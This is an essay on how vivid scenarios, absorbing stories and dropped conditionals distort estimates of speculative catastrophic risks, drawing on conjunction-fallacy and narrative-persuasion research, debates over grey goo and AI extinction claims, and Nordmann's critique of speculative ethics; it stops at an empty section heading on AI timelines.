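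Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain most events through one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes were the better forecasters in his main study, but the scenario exercises inflated their estimates more than those of hedgehogs. A fox can usually see how a story might come true, even when a hedgehog would reject it for not fitting his theory. This suggests that open-mindedness alone may not protect a research field from compelling stories.

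### Dangers that nobody lists

The estimate for the bare description may also be wrong. Ana's 10% might be too low because "a global catastrophe" brought so little to mind.

Engineers try to avoid such omissions by drawing fault trees, diagrams that sort a system's possible failures into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when a branch is missing. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start. The full version had branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". Some participants saw the full tree, and others saw one without three of the main branches. Both groups estimated how many of 100 failures belonged under each branch they saw.

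People who saw the shorter tree should have moved all the failures from the missing branches into "all other problems". Experienced mechanics raised that category by only about half the right amount, and non-mechanics did worse. The mechanics knew that cars have ignition systems, but they didn't use that knowledge because the diagram looked complete. Splitting one branch into two also made it seem more important, as support theory would later predict.

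Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people neglect causes left out of a fault tree. People may not think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which causes belong in which category, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. For a speculative risk, all three could apply at once, because nobody has seen the failure happen, its categories are vague, and the people who list its causes are often the only specialists.

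The Istanbul forecasters who judged the bare suspension were like the mechanics with the shorter tree, except that they had no branches at all. If they had overlooked Poland, they would have been right to give a higher figure once someone mentioned it, so a scenario can help correct for a neglected risk. But a single scenario corrects only for neglect of the route it describes, and a fault tree lists only failures. Someone who studies a detailed tree of disasters without an equally detailed account of how people might prevent or recover from them has corrected only for overlooked ways things could go wrong.

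### Is the fallacy a matter of wording?

The best-known conjunction problem concerns Linda, a fictional 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. Perhaps the students reasoned correctly but misunderstood the question, taking "bank teller" to mean a teller who was not a feminist, or "probable" to mean something like "plausible".

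Clearer wording helped somewhat. When the first option described Linda as a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, 57% of students still rated the feminist teller as more likely. When students chose which description to bet $10 on, 56% chose the feminist teller. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on a version that let them compare the two options directly.

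Asking for a number of people instead of a percentage helped much more. When students estimated the percentage of men who had had a heart attack and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did. The error rate fell to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55.

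The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has used such results to argue that the fallacy largely comes from asking about probabilities instead of frequencies. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins has some sympathy for Gigerenzer's approach, but less for his attempt to discredit the original findings. A large replication also counts against the strongest version of Gigerenzer's claim, because it found that asking about frequencies does not reliably remove the fallacy. In *Frequency Estimation and Semantic Ambiguity Do Not Eliminate Conjunction Bias, When It Occurs* (2021), Chandrashekar and colleagues asked 1,032 people frequency questions about Linda and another fictional character, James. The fallacy appeared for Linda, and ambiguity in the word "and" did not explain it. It did not appear for James, although that problem was also designed to produce it.

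Most of these remedies work by helping people notice that one description includes the other. But someone who reads a published scenario usually sees only the scenario, like the second group in Istanbul. When separate groups judged the two descriptions of Linda, doctoral students with advanced training in decision science did no better than undergraduates. Knowledge of the subject may not help either. Practising physicians ranked an unlikely symptom paired with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone in 91% of cases, even though both options were on the same list. Tversky and Kahneman caution that they designed their problems to elicit such errors, so these percentages don't show how often people make them in ordinary work.

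People might also prefer the longer description because it tells them more. A forecast of 6% to 9% inflation is more useful than one of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. If someone asks what Linda is doing now, "bank teller and feminist" is arguably the better answer. Tversky and Kahneman accept this but doubt that it fully explains the fallacy, which also appears in bets and numerical estimates. It may still explain how good-story bias enters published research without anyone reasoning badly. An author who wants to be informative writes about an invasion and its consequences, because "relations might break down somehow" tells readers little. Readers may then wrongly assume that the author chose the scenario because it was likely.

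### Extinction as an outcome with many routes

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Yudkowsky applied these findings to threats to human survival and argued that vivid scenarios could lead people to spend money on the wrong defences. For example, they might pay more for diplomacy to prevent China from waging war with nanotechnology than for a defence against nanotechnological attack from any source, although the defence would cover more cases.

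A study he cites found this pattern with a smaller danger. Business students about to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, one group would pay $17.19 for cover on the flight home, another $13.90 for both flights, and a third $7.44 for the whole trip. The students would pay more for policies that covered less, presumably because a particular flight is easier to picture than a trip.

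Yudkowsky applied the same criticism to reassurance. Suppose someone says a technology is safe because an international commission will develop it first, keep it from spreading, and build a defence that works against every accident and attack. If survival depends on all of those steps, each added step is another way for the reassurance to be wrong, even though it makes the account sound more thorough.

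People also tend to overestimate the chance that every one of several events will happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one will. A plan with seven independent steps, each 90% likely to succeed, has only a 48% chance of succeeding at every step. If there are seven independent dangers, each 10% likely, the chance of at least one disaster is 52%. Yudkowsky notes that extinction could happen in any of several ways, including some that nobody has foreseen, so several unlikely dangers may add up to a serious one. Readers who find each story far-fetched could underestimate the total risk.

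This is a valid point about how to combine probabilities, but it doesn't establish what they are. If each of the seven dangers has a one-in-a-million chance, the total is still about seven in a million. Support theory also suggests that someone who estimates the dangers one at a time will overestimate each one relative to the whole. Yudkowsky's chapter does not settle which error is larger for extinction, since none of the experiments it draws on concerned extinction. The chapter also claims that every experimental attempt to disprove the fallacy has failed, which is hard to reconcile with how far the error rate fell when students counted men instead of estimating percentages.

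### Judging the outcome first

A reader can guard against both errors by writing down a probability for the bare outcome before reading a scenario that leads to it. This gives her the comparison that the second group of forecasters lacked.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 2% chance that a laboratory accident will kill a million people by 2050. She then reads a detailed account of a virus escaping from a vaccine laboratory and killing a million people by that date, and it seems 3% likely to her. Her two estimates are inconsistent, because the account describes only one way such an accident could happen. She must lower the 3% or raise the 2%.

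Her choice should depend on what the account added. If she had never considered vaccine laboratories and, on reflection, thinks they add 0.5 percentage points, she should raise her estimate for the outcome to 2.5% and give the account itself no more than 0.5%. If her 2% already included such laboratories, a vivid description of one is no reason to change it. In either case, she should spend as much effort on how people might contain an outbreak as the author spent on how one might start.

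The same procedure works for a reassuring story. Before reading a company's account of how its safeguards will stop an accident, Ana can write down how likely she thinks an accident is. After reading it, she can check whether it describes a safeguard she had overlooked or only adds detail about one she had already counted.

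## How absorbing stories change what readers and researchers believe

The scenarios that misled the forecasters in Istanbul were one sentence long, whereas books and films about catastrophe last for hours, and audiences may come to care about the people in them. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, tested whether getting lost in a story changes what people believe about the real world. They called this "transportation", a melding of attention, mental imagery and feeling. They proposed that a transported reader temporarily loses access to facts that contradict the story, and so is less likely to argue with it.

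### What transported readers believed

The first three experiments used a nine-page true story, adapted from a bestselling book, in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Students read it, then answered questions about things the story implied but did not state, such as how often stabbings kill people in the United States and whether psychiatric patients should go out unsupervised. They also rated 15 statements about their reading, for instance that they could picture themselves in the scene or that their minds had wandered. These ratings added up to a transportation score between 15 and 105.

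Green and Brock split the 97 students in the first experiment into two halves by how transported they were. Answers to two questions about the frequency of stabbings were added into a score from 2 to 16. The more transported half averaged 11.35 and the other half 10.26, a gap of about one answer category on one of the two questions. More transported readers also favoured tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, but this difference became statistically clear only when Green and Brock pooled all three experiments.

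Green and Brock tested whether people who already think the world is violent find a violent story more absorbing. They asked another 50 students about their beliefs five to nine weeks before the students read the story. These beliefs did not predict how transported the students became.

In the second experiment, students went back through the story and circled anything that rang false. The more transported half circled about 4 passages on average, and the less transported half between 10 and 11. Students who enjoy effortful thinking circled no more than the others. Reviewers of research on speculative risks also look for flaws, so the gap between the two halves may matter more for them than the small shift in beliefs. Absorbed readers may overlook flaws, or readers who notice flaws may find it hard to become absorbed.

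Only the fourth experiment changed how transported people were. Students read a story about a starving boy and his dog, stranded on the ice, who cannot bring themselves to kill each other. Some read it as they would read for pleasure. Others looked for words too hard for a nine- or ten-year-old, which lowered their average transportation score from 63.8 to 59.0. On a seven-point scale of agreement with the story's lessons about loyalty, the ordinary readers averaged 4.86, those looking for hard words 4.65, and people who had not read the story 4.50. Those looking for hard words therefore averaged 0.15 points above the non-readers, less than half the ordinary readers' gap of 0.36.

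This experiment is the best evidence that absorption itself changes beliefs, but it is not very strong. The readers who hunted for words remembered slightly less of the story, and when Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a memory test, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically reliable. The beliefs were also about loyalty, so the experiment doesn't directly show that absorption changes estimates of probability.

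### Labelling the story as fiction

Green and Brock told some readers that the story was a factual report and others that it came from a fiction magazine. In the third experiment, they told another group that it was a doctor's dream. The label did not change how transported readers were, and it had no consistent effect on their beliefs.

One possible reason is that readers ignored the label. About a third of readers in the third experiment later gave the wrong answer about whether the events had really happened. In the fourth experiment, students therefore had to mark the story as fact or fiction before reading it. Nearly all remembered the answer, but the label still made no detectable difference. With only about 80 readers per label, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Even so, an author who prefaces a catastrophe scenario with a note that it is only an illustration shouldn't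 assume the note will stop readers from treating the story as information about the world.

### How strong the effect is

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled 37 results on beliefs from 7,376 people. The correlation between exposure to a story and beliefs that agree with it was 0.17. If half the people had read the story, a randomly chosen reader would hold a belief closer to the story's than a randomly chosen non-reader would about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. The evidence was mixed on whether it matters if a story is fictional, which makes Green and Brock's result on labels less secure.

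Reviews of health campaigns found weaker effects. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* reports a correlation of only 0.063 across 25 studies, and no significant effect for printed stories. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* found that statistics changed beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. That is reassuring for topics such as smoking, where readers can weigh a story against death rates. No such rates exist for an unprecedented catastrophe, so a story about one may have more influence, though these studies of health messages cannot confirm it.

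### Bostrom's argument for good-story bias

Green and Brock's readers each read one story, but Nick Bostrom was concerned about the effect of a lifetime of them. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he noted that much of what people hear about the future comes from films, television and novels. If these shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people will tend to overestimate the probability of the futures writers choose because they make good stories, since those will feel familiar. Bostrom's example of a neglected future is humanity suddenly dying out, without warning and without a successor. Few people would pay to watch that, but he thought it might be much more probable than human heroes fighting off robot warriors.

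His correction was to raise the probability of boring hypotheses and lower that of dramatic ones. He expected this to shift probability towards existential risks that are hard to turn into a story, and possibly to increase the total probability of existential catastrophe.

Whether the total rises depends on how the catastrophes are divided between dramatic and dull futures. Let $D$ be the probability that someone gives to all dramatic futures together and $B$ the probability she gives to all dull ones. Let $D_x$ and $B_x$ be the parts of each that end in existential catastrophe. If she multiplies the dramatic futures by some factor $w$ below 1 and rescales everything to add up to 100%, the new probability of catastrophe is

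$$\frac{w D_x + B_x}{w D + B}$$

Giving dramatic futures less weight raises the estimated probability of catastrophe only if catastrophes make up a larger share of the dull futures than of the dramatic ones. Suppose Ana assigns a probability of 30% to dramatic futures, 70% to dull ones, and 8% to catastrophe overall. She then halves the weight of the dramatic futures and rescales the probabilities to total 100%. If only 1 of the 8 percentage points comes from dramatic futures, because the heroes usually win, her estimate of catastrophe rises to 8.8%. If 6 of the 8 come from dramatic futures, it falls to 5.9%.

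Bostrom's remark is plausible for films, which usually need survivors. But his correction also raises the estimated probability of the dullest future, in which life carries on much as before, so someone who worries mostly about spectacular catastrophes should worry less after applying it.

### Testing the bias and sizing the correction

Bostrom presented the bias as a supposition and gave no figure for it. An experimenter could test it by randomly assigning people to watch several films about robot uprisings or about something else, then asking them weeks later how probable they think various futures are. If Bostrom is right, the first group should rate a robot uprising as more probable than the second group does, and may rate futures that nobody has filmed as less probable. Green and Brock's questions about stabbings come close to this test, but the students answered them immediately after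 reading, and the difference was small.

To estimate the size of the correction, a researcher would need events whose true frequency she knows. She could compare people's estimates for causes of death that often appear in films with their estimates for equally common causes that rarely do. If people overrated the first kind by a factor of two relative to the second, 1/2 would be a reasonable first guess for $w$, though a bias about murder may not carry over to extinction. Bostrom warned against moving too quickly from biases about personal risks to conclusions about existential ones.

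Fiction could also make a risk easier to dismiss. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that films about killer robots have this effect because they make an AI takeover seem to belong with superhero villains. They want to mobilise the public in favour of AI regulation, and when they tested messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. The test measured the messages' potential to mobilise people, not whether people believed them, so it doesn't settle whether films make a takeover seem more or less likely. If some people overestimate the likelihood of film-like futures and others immediately reject them, applying the same correction to everyone would make one group's estimates worse.

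People can also dismiss a claim because of what it sounds like. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) describes a *Washington Post* article on students at elite universities who had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". The article quoted critics who thought claims about the danger sounded more like religion than research. Resembling religion or science fiction doesn't refute a claim, just as a suspect motive doesn't. A story about clever students gripped by a doomsday belief is also compelling, so readers of the article should be wary of that story too.

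For now, nobody can justify a precise value of $w$. Someone making a decision could try several values, such as 1/2 and 1/5, and see whether the decision changes. The correction should apply only to the part of an estimate that rests on a feeling of plausibility. If Ana's figure comes from counts of laboratory leaks, the number of films about leaks is no reason to lower it.

### What makes a theory interesting to researchers

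There is little evidence that researchers are better protected than Green and Brock's students. According to a 2014 summary on OnFiction, a website about the psychology of fiction, a meta-analysis by van Laer and colleagues found more transportation among people with more education and among those familiar with a story's genre. Specialists in catastrophic risk tend to have both. This doesn't show that they are more easily persuaded, or whether expert knowledge helps them spot errors in a story about their own field.

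Researchers may also be drawn to ideas for reasons unrelated to plot or characters. In *That's Interesting!* (1971), the sociologist Murray Davis argued that people consider theorists great because their theories are interesting, not because the theories are true. After examining famous social theories, he concluded that an interesting theory denies something its audience assumes, while an uninteresting one confirms it. He drew this rule from theories that had succeeded, so we can't tell from it how many equally surprising theories were forgotten.

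Bostrom's good-story bias favours futures that are familiar from fiction, whereas on Davis's account researchers are attracted to claims that upset expectations. Which claims do this depends on the audience. "Humanity will probably die out this century" is an interesting thesis to people who assume that civilisation will continue, but at an institute where everyone takes the danger for granted, the interesting thesis is that they are wrong. A researcher could therefore gain attention by exaggerating a risk to one audience and debunking it to another.

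Researchers can reasonably study a claim because it interests them. A philosopher may spend ten years on a scenario she gives a 1% chance, because she enjoys the puzzle or because the scenario would be bad enough to matter even at 1%. She makes an error only if her enjoyment raises her estimate. One way to check for this is to ask her to rate many hypotheses for interest and probability, then see whether she gives the ones she finds more interesting a higher probability than equally informed people who find them dull.

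Readers can make this error even if no researcher does. Suppose a field has ten surprising hypotheses and ten dull ones, all equally probable, and researchers write nine papers on the surprising ones for every paper on the dull ones. A reader who treats the amount of discussion as a sign of probability will be misled by a selection effect. Stories by Bostrom, the philosopher who named good-story bias, may also contribute to that bias. One interviewee in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the "wonderful stories" in books on AI by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

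### Experiments on AI risk narratives

Some critics of research on existential risk from AI worry that its dramatic claims distract people from existing harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants in three groups saw five news headlines with short opening texts about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI, and a fourth group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

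Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 points in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the increase was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests.

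The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second study, participants who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference was borderline statistically significant and did not appear in the larger third study. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

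*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that Hoes had announced the result in a post that called existential risk "sci-fi doom". But it accepted the finding and noted that any bias on her part would have favored the opposite result, which makes the finding more convincing.

The experiments are good evidence against one simple version of the distraction claim. They are less informative about competition for money or newspaper space, because a participant can rate two dangers highly without taking anything from either, while an editor has to choose. They also provide little evidence about absorbing stories. Five headlines have no characters or plot, and the experiments didn't compare a story with a plain report of the same claims, so the increase in concern could be an ordinary response to news. The results also can't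 show whether the participants' new beliefs were more accurate.

A survey of people at a public talk has the same difficulty. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In March 2026, Soares summarised the case at Harvard and then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 audience members gave before and afterwards. They estimated the probability of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies developed AI largely unimpeded, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and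 none lowered theirs. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, 2 lowered their estimates and 8 didn't change theirs.

People also became more confident, especially those whose estimates rose. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that the audience had updated their beliefs, but an absorbing story could also make people more confident. No control group heard a different talk, the audience had chosen to attend, and one of the two researchers was promoting his own book. The survey shows that an hour of discussion can change newcomers' stated views, but it doesn't show whether argument, storytelling or social pressure changed them.

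### When a parable stands in for evidence

The book makes much of its case through parables. One is about intelligent aliens who care intensely that the number of stones in a nest should be prime. The parable helps readers grasp the idea that an intelligent being might have goals that seem pointless to humans, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that the aliens don't exist.

Another reader might claim that any sufficiently intelligent being must come to value what humans value. The parable offers her a possible counterexample. If she finds no contradiction in it, she has some reason to doubt that such a being must share human values, because one coherent exception, even an invented one, refutes a claim about what must happen.

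A reader who finishes the parable thinking that the AI systems companies build will probably have alien goals is using the story in place of evidence. The authors could have written it just as easily if such systems were likely to turn out kind, so its existence is almost no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of about 1). Somebody else could write an equally charming parable about aliens who begin by counting stones and grow into generous neighbours. To judge how likely either outcome is, the reader needs evidence about how training shapes AI systems' goals.

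Both critics and sympathisers can separate the book's argument from its presentation. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) critically examines the book and the AI 2027 scenario. He reduces both to a chain of claims and examines each one: that AI will rapidly improve itself, that this will produce superintelligence, and that the result will be lethally at odds with human interests. Trippenbach and colleagues are much more favourable to the conclusion, which they say logical analysis and leading experts support, but they expect most people to recoil from a message as stark as the book's title. A reader can use El Louadi's method by writing out the chain, crossing out the parables, and noting what still supports each claim. If a claim has no support left, the book was relying on a story in place of evidence.

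## Nanotechnology and the critique of speculative ethics

Grey goo is a scenario in which microscopic machines that copy themselves consume all life on Earth. The engineer Eric Drexler described it in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. Philosophers later disagreed about whether such remote possibilities deserve attention. Critics of speculative ethics pointed to an error in which a writer introduces a possibility with "if" and then treats it as settled. This error can occur without any parable or vivid character.

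### How grey goo spread

Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines small enough to put individual molecules in place. An assembler could build almost anything, including copies of itself. If every machine made one copy an hour, a single machine would become about 17 million in a day and 280 trillion in two days, as long as material and energy lasted. Drexler warned that such artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He thought they could easily prove impossible to stop, "at least if we make no preparation". According to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, the idea took up only two paragraphs and a footnote in the book, but a 1986 article in *Omni* magazine helped it reach a wide audience.

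Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, revived the scenario in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for *Wired* magazine. By his account, Drexler's book had reassured him about the future when he read it in the 1980s. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or not soon. In 1999 one of them told him that electronic circuits made of single molecules had become practical. Joy reread the book and found he had forgotten most of its long section on dangers. He now thought that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years", and that grey goo could follow from a simple laboratory accident.

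The news that changed Joy's mind was about molecular circuits rather than self-copying machines. He connected the two by predicting that the circuits would make a lot of money and so attract investment to all of nanotechnology. He also recalled the Borg, the half-robotic villains of *Star Trek*, and a novel about an engineered plague, and wondered why such nightmares had not worried him earlier. Good-story bias may have played a part, but the essay doesn't show how much. The twenty years he allowed ended in 2020 without an assembler, which counts against the forecast, though forecasts of "quite likely" will sometimes be wrong.

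Others explained the fear of grey goo by its motives. According to World Wide Words, a website about the English language, the writer Michael Lewis called the fear an allegory of feeling obsolete in middle age. His explanation doesn't address whether anyone could build the self-replicating machines.

Drexler returned to that question in 2004, in a paper with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. They argued that molecular manufacturing does not need self-copying machines, because systems that don't copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient. They accepted that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators, but said that nobody could build one with the tools of the time. Phoenix added that such a replicator could only come from deliberate and difficult engineering, not from an accident. According to University of Toronto Magazine, they also argued that natural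 materials differ too much in their chemistry for one machine to feed on all of them.

These arguments weaken Joy's warning about an accident much more than any warning about deliberate misuse, which Phoenix and Drexler considered a serious concern. Drexler did have a motive to play down grey goo, since he had spent years promoting the technology and complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) that fear of grey goo had hampered public debate about it. But engineers and chemists without that motive can check his and Phoenix's claims about efficiency and materials.

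### Nordmann's "if and then"

Three years later, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised both enthusiasts and opponents of such futures because they tend to treat a hypothetical technology as if it were on its way. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) is mainly about human enhancement, including proposals to extend life indefinitely or connect minds to machines, but it also mentions molecular manufacturing.

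One of Nordmann's examples concerns ageing. If people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Nordmann accepts this conditional. In the shortened version, anyone who now doubts that research can defeat ageing is complicit in murder. Dropping the condition turns the question into a demand to support the research, however unlikely it is to succeed. Nordmann calls this move "foreshortening the conditional". He doesn't quote anyone who makes the claim about ageing in quite this form, but he finds milder versions of the move in newspapers, workshop minutes and academic work.

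An invented argument about grey goo shows how unlikely a scenario can become when it depends on several steps. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will build machines that copy themselves out of plant matter, a 20% chance that such machines would escape if built, and a 10% chance that they would spread through the world's forests if they escaped. The chance of all three happening is then 0.2%.

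| What the writer says | Chance of this step if the earlier steps happen | Chance of all the steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| "Engineers could one day build machines that copy themselves out of plant matter." | 10% | 10% |
| "One of these machines will sooner or later escape from a laboratory." | 20% | 2% |
| "Governments must decide now how to stop the escaped machines from stripping the world's forests." | 10% | 0.2% |

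The probability falls fifty-fold while the verbs get firmer, from "could" to "will" to "must". A reader who forgets each condition by the next sentence will come away thinking the danger has a 10% probability, when Ana's figures imply 0.2%.

Nordmann also described how writers make the missing condition seem unnecessary. A *Guardian* article discussed a prediction that people would routinely use brain implants within thirty years, and defended it as the most conservative of a range of scenarios. The prediction could still be far-fetched if the other scenarios were even more so.

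Other writers relied on extrapolation. Participants in a 2006 workshop noted that paralysed patients could spell out words through a brain-computer link at 40 bits a minute, compared with 2 bits in 2002. They suggested in their draft minutes that such links might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at "a similar rate". That forecast depends heavily on what "a similar rate" means. At 8 bits a letter, ordinary speech of about 150 five-letter words a minute comes to 6,000 bits. Patients would have reached that level by about 2013 if the speed had kept multiplying as it had since 2002, but would have managed only 173 bits, or 22 letters, a minute by 2020 if it had kept rising by the same number of bits each year.

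Nordmann doubted that such work was leading towards speech. But in 2023, two research groups in California reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, so the workshop's conclusion was not absurd, even though its argument was weak.

Nordmann's criticism of Bostrom calls for similar caution. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that it was at least as unwarranted to assume that artificial intelligence was impossible, or thousands of years away, as to assume the opposite. He concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann objected that Bostrom had shifted the burden of proof onto doubters, and that a lack of certainty does not make two outcomes equally probable. The second point is right, but Bostrom asked people only to consider the possibility, so he was still treating it as hypothetical.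 Nordmann gave little argument for calling that possibility "incredible", and twenty years of progress in AI have made the word harder to defend.

### What attention costs

Even a carefully worded conditional takes time to discuss, and Nordmann called ethical concern a scarce resource. An ethicist who spends a year on mind-reading machines cannot spend that year on deep-brain stimulation, in which electrodes already alter patients' movements and moods. *Against nanoethics*, a Soft Machines blog post about his argument, calls this an opportunity cost. The philosopher Armin Grunwald quotes a later article in which Nordmann and Arie Rip complained that most ethical work on nanotechnology was too futuristic and neglected gradual developments that mattered more.

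Nordmann supported this claim with examples rather than a count of papers or grants. The experiments on AI headlines don't settle the matter either, because they measured public concern rather than how researchers spend their time.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the focus on speculation was a distraction. She argued that ethicists and scientists should work on whatever would do most to promote what is valuable, whether or not it concerns the present. Excluding speculative scenarios, in her view, would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. She also noted that a cost-benefit analysis can favour preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it is bad enough, while a rule that counted only "credible" threats would ignore that outcome.

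Dismissing every future that feels incredible could also let bias in. Roache observed that people's judgments of a scenario's likelihood depend partly on how desirable they find it, so someone who follows this rule may be dismissing the futures she would hate to see.

If escaped machines in Ana's example would kill all eight billion people, her 0.2% corresponds to an expected 16 million deaths. A nanoparticle in a common product that has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people corresponds to an expected 5,000. The first number is far larger, but Ana's choice of work should depend on how much she can reduce each danger. If nobody knows how the machines would work, a year of study might remove one ten-thousandth of the risk, saving an expected 1,600 lives. If a year of toxicology would halve the danger from the nanoparticle, it would save an expected 2,500. With a better understanding of the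 machines, the order could easily reverse. Roache's principle is consistent with either answer, and Nordmann has to defend his preference for the present case by case.

Large stakes also make it easier for researchers to reach the conclusion they want. If Ana had put the risk at 0.00002% instead of 0.2%, the expected deaths would have fallen from 16 million to 1,600, and no one could have told from past events which figure was better. Researchers can therefore choose a number that makes a subject seem important or one that justifies ignoring it, depending on which they prefer. Nordmann's insistence that people give reasons for believing something is possible helps guard against both.

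### How much of Nordmann's case survives

Nordmann complained that if-and-then arguments make scenarios seem more probable than they are. Roache set this complaint aside because it was not enough by itself to rule out speculation. It still stands as a criticism of bad arguments, and it is the most useful part of Nordmann's paper for anyone who reads about speculative risks.

He argued that such questions are unintelligible because people have no standpoint from which to judge whether a humanity with a different nature would be better. This argument is less relevant to catastrophes, since people can already judge that everyone's death would be bad.

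Nordmann also contrasted speculative ethics with the response to global warming, where people first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. That order makes sense when there is a trend to measure. He described another approach, the virtue of patience, in which ethicists wait for an actual problem to appear, as they did with toxic nanoparticles. Patience works when the early cases are small and someone can still correct the mistake, but the first case of an existential risk may leave no chance to correct it.

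Research on catastrophes also cannot follow his suggestion that critics need not sort better scenarios from worse ones and can simply examine the visions behind research that already has funding. That may be enough for judging a research programme's promises, but someone trying to prevent an accident has to ask which accidents are more likely. Looking at what has been funded does not answer that question, because nobody seeks funding to cause an accident.

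Nordmann did allow for thought experiments, which philosophers take seriously enough to learn from without believing them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, likewise finds unrealistic cases easier to justify in the foundations of ethics than in applied work. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School goes further, saying that idealised technologies can yield only theoretical knowledge, not practical recommendations.

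Robert Freitas's work on grey goo suggests that this critique is too strict. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* treats the scenario as a technical problem. According to Nanowerk, Freitas analysed how fast self-replicating machines could in theory consume the biosphere and what physical signatures they would leave. Knowing those signatures could help someone design a warning system, and Freitas could work them out without assuming that the machines would be built.

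### A check for dropped conditions

Readers can turn Nordmann's criticism into a simple test. They mark every word that introduces a condition, such as "if", "could", "might", "once" or "suppose", and write down what would have to be true. They then check whether the conclusion still states each condition. An author may drop a condition only after giving evidence that it holds. If A leads to B and B leads to C, it follows only that C will happen if A does.

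Joy's essay shows how easily a reader can miss the conditions attached to a warning. After calling assemblers quite likely, he wrote that "we run a grave risk" of destroying the biosphere as a consequence of "obtaining the great power of nanotechnology". Only the second phrase includes the condition that someone builds assemblers. Joy also quoted Drexler's proviso about making no preparation, but left it out of his own warning. With both conditions stated, his claim is that if someone builds assemblers that can survive in the open, and nobody has prepared for them, an accident might destroy the biosphere.

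Reassuring claims, too, can be reported without their conditions. The Institute of Physics announced Phoenix and Drexler's paper under the title "Nanotechnology Pioneer Slays Grey Goo Myths". Phoenix and Drexler had said that nobody could build a runaway replicator with the tools of 2004, and that one would not arise by accident. Someone who read only the title would learn neither condition and might conclude that nobody could ever build one.

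Conditions can also be implicit in nouns and tenses. "The escaped machines" presupposes that the machines exist and have escaped, and "when these technologies arrive" presupposes that they will. The reader should ask whether each thing the conclusion mentions exists yet.

A recommendation can be sound even though its condition will probably never hold. Families buy fire insurance without expecting a fire, and "prepare now in case the machines escape" may be good advice if preparing is cheap enough. But the words "in case" need to stay so that the reader remembers to ask how likely an escape is. The check cannot establish that likelihood. To judge whether 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that someone would build the machines, Ana needs evidence about chemistry and engineering, such as the obstacles that Phoenix and Drexler described.

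## Predicted dates for human-level AI: tests for wishful thinking and funding motives

Bill Joy expected molecular assemblers within about twenty years. People who forecast human-level AI have often chosen a similar interval. Sceptics have suggested that they may do so because they hope to live to see the technology, or because announcing that it is close may win them money and attention.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Timelines affect how urgently people treat the risks of AI. They are easier to test for motivated reasoning than estimates of extinction risk, because forecasters have published many dates since the 1950s and researchers can compare those dates with the forecasters' ages and jobs.

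### Just in time to be saved

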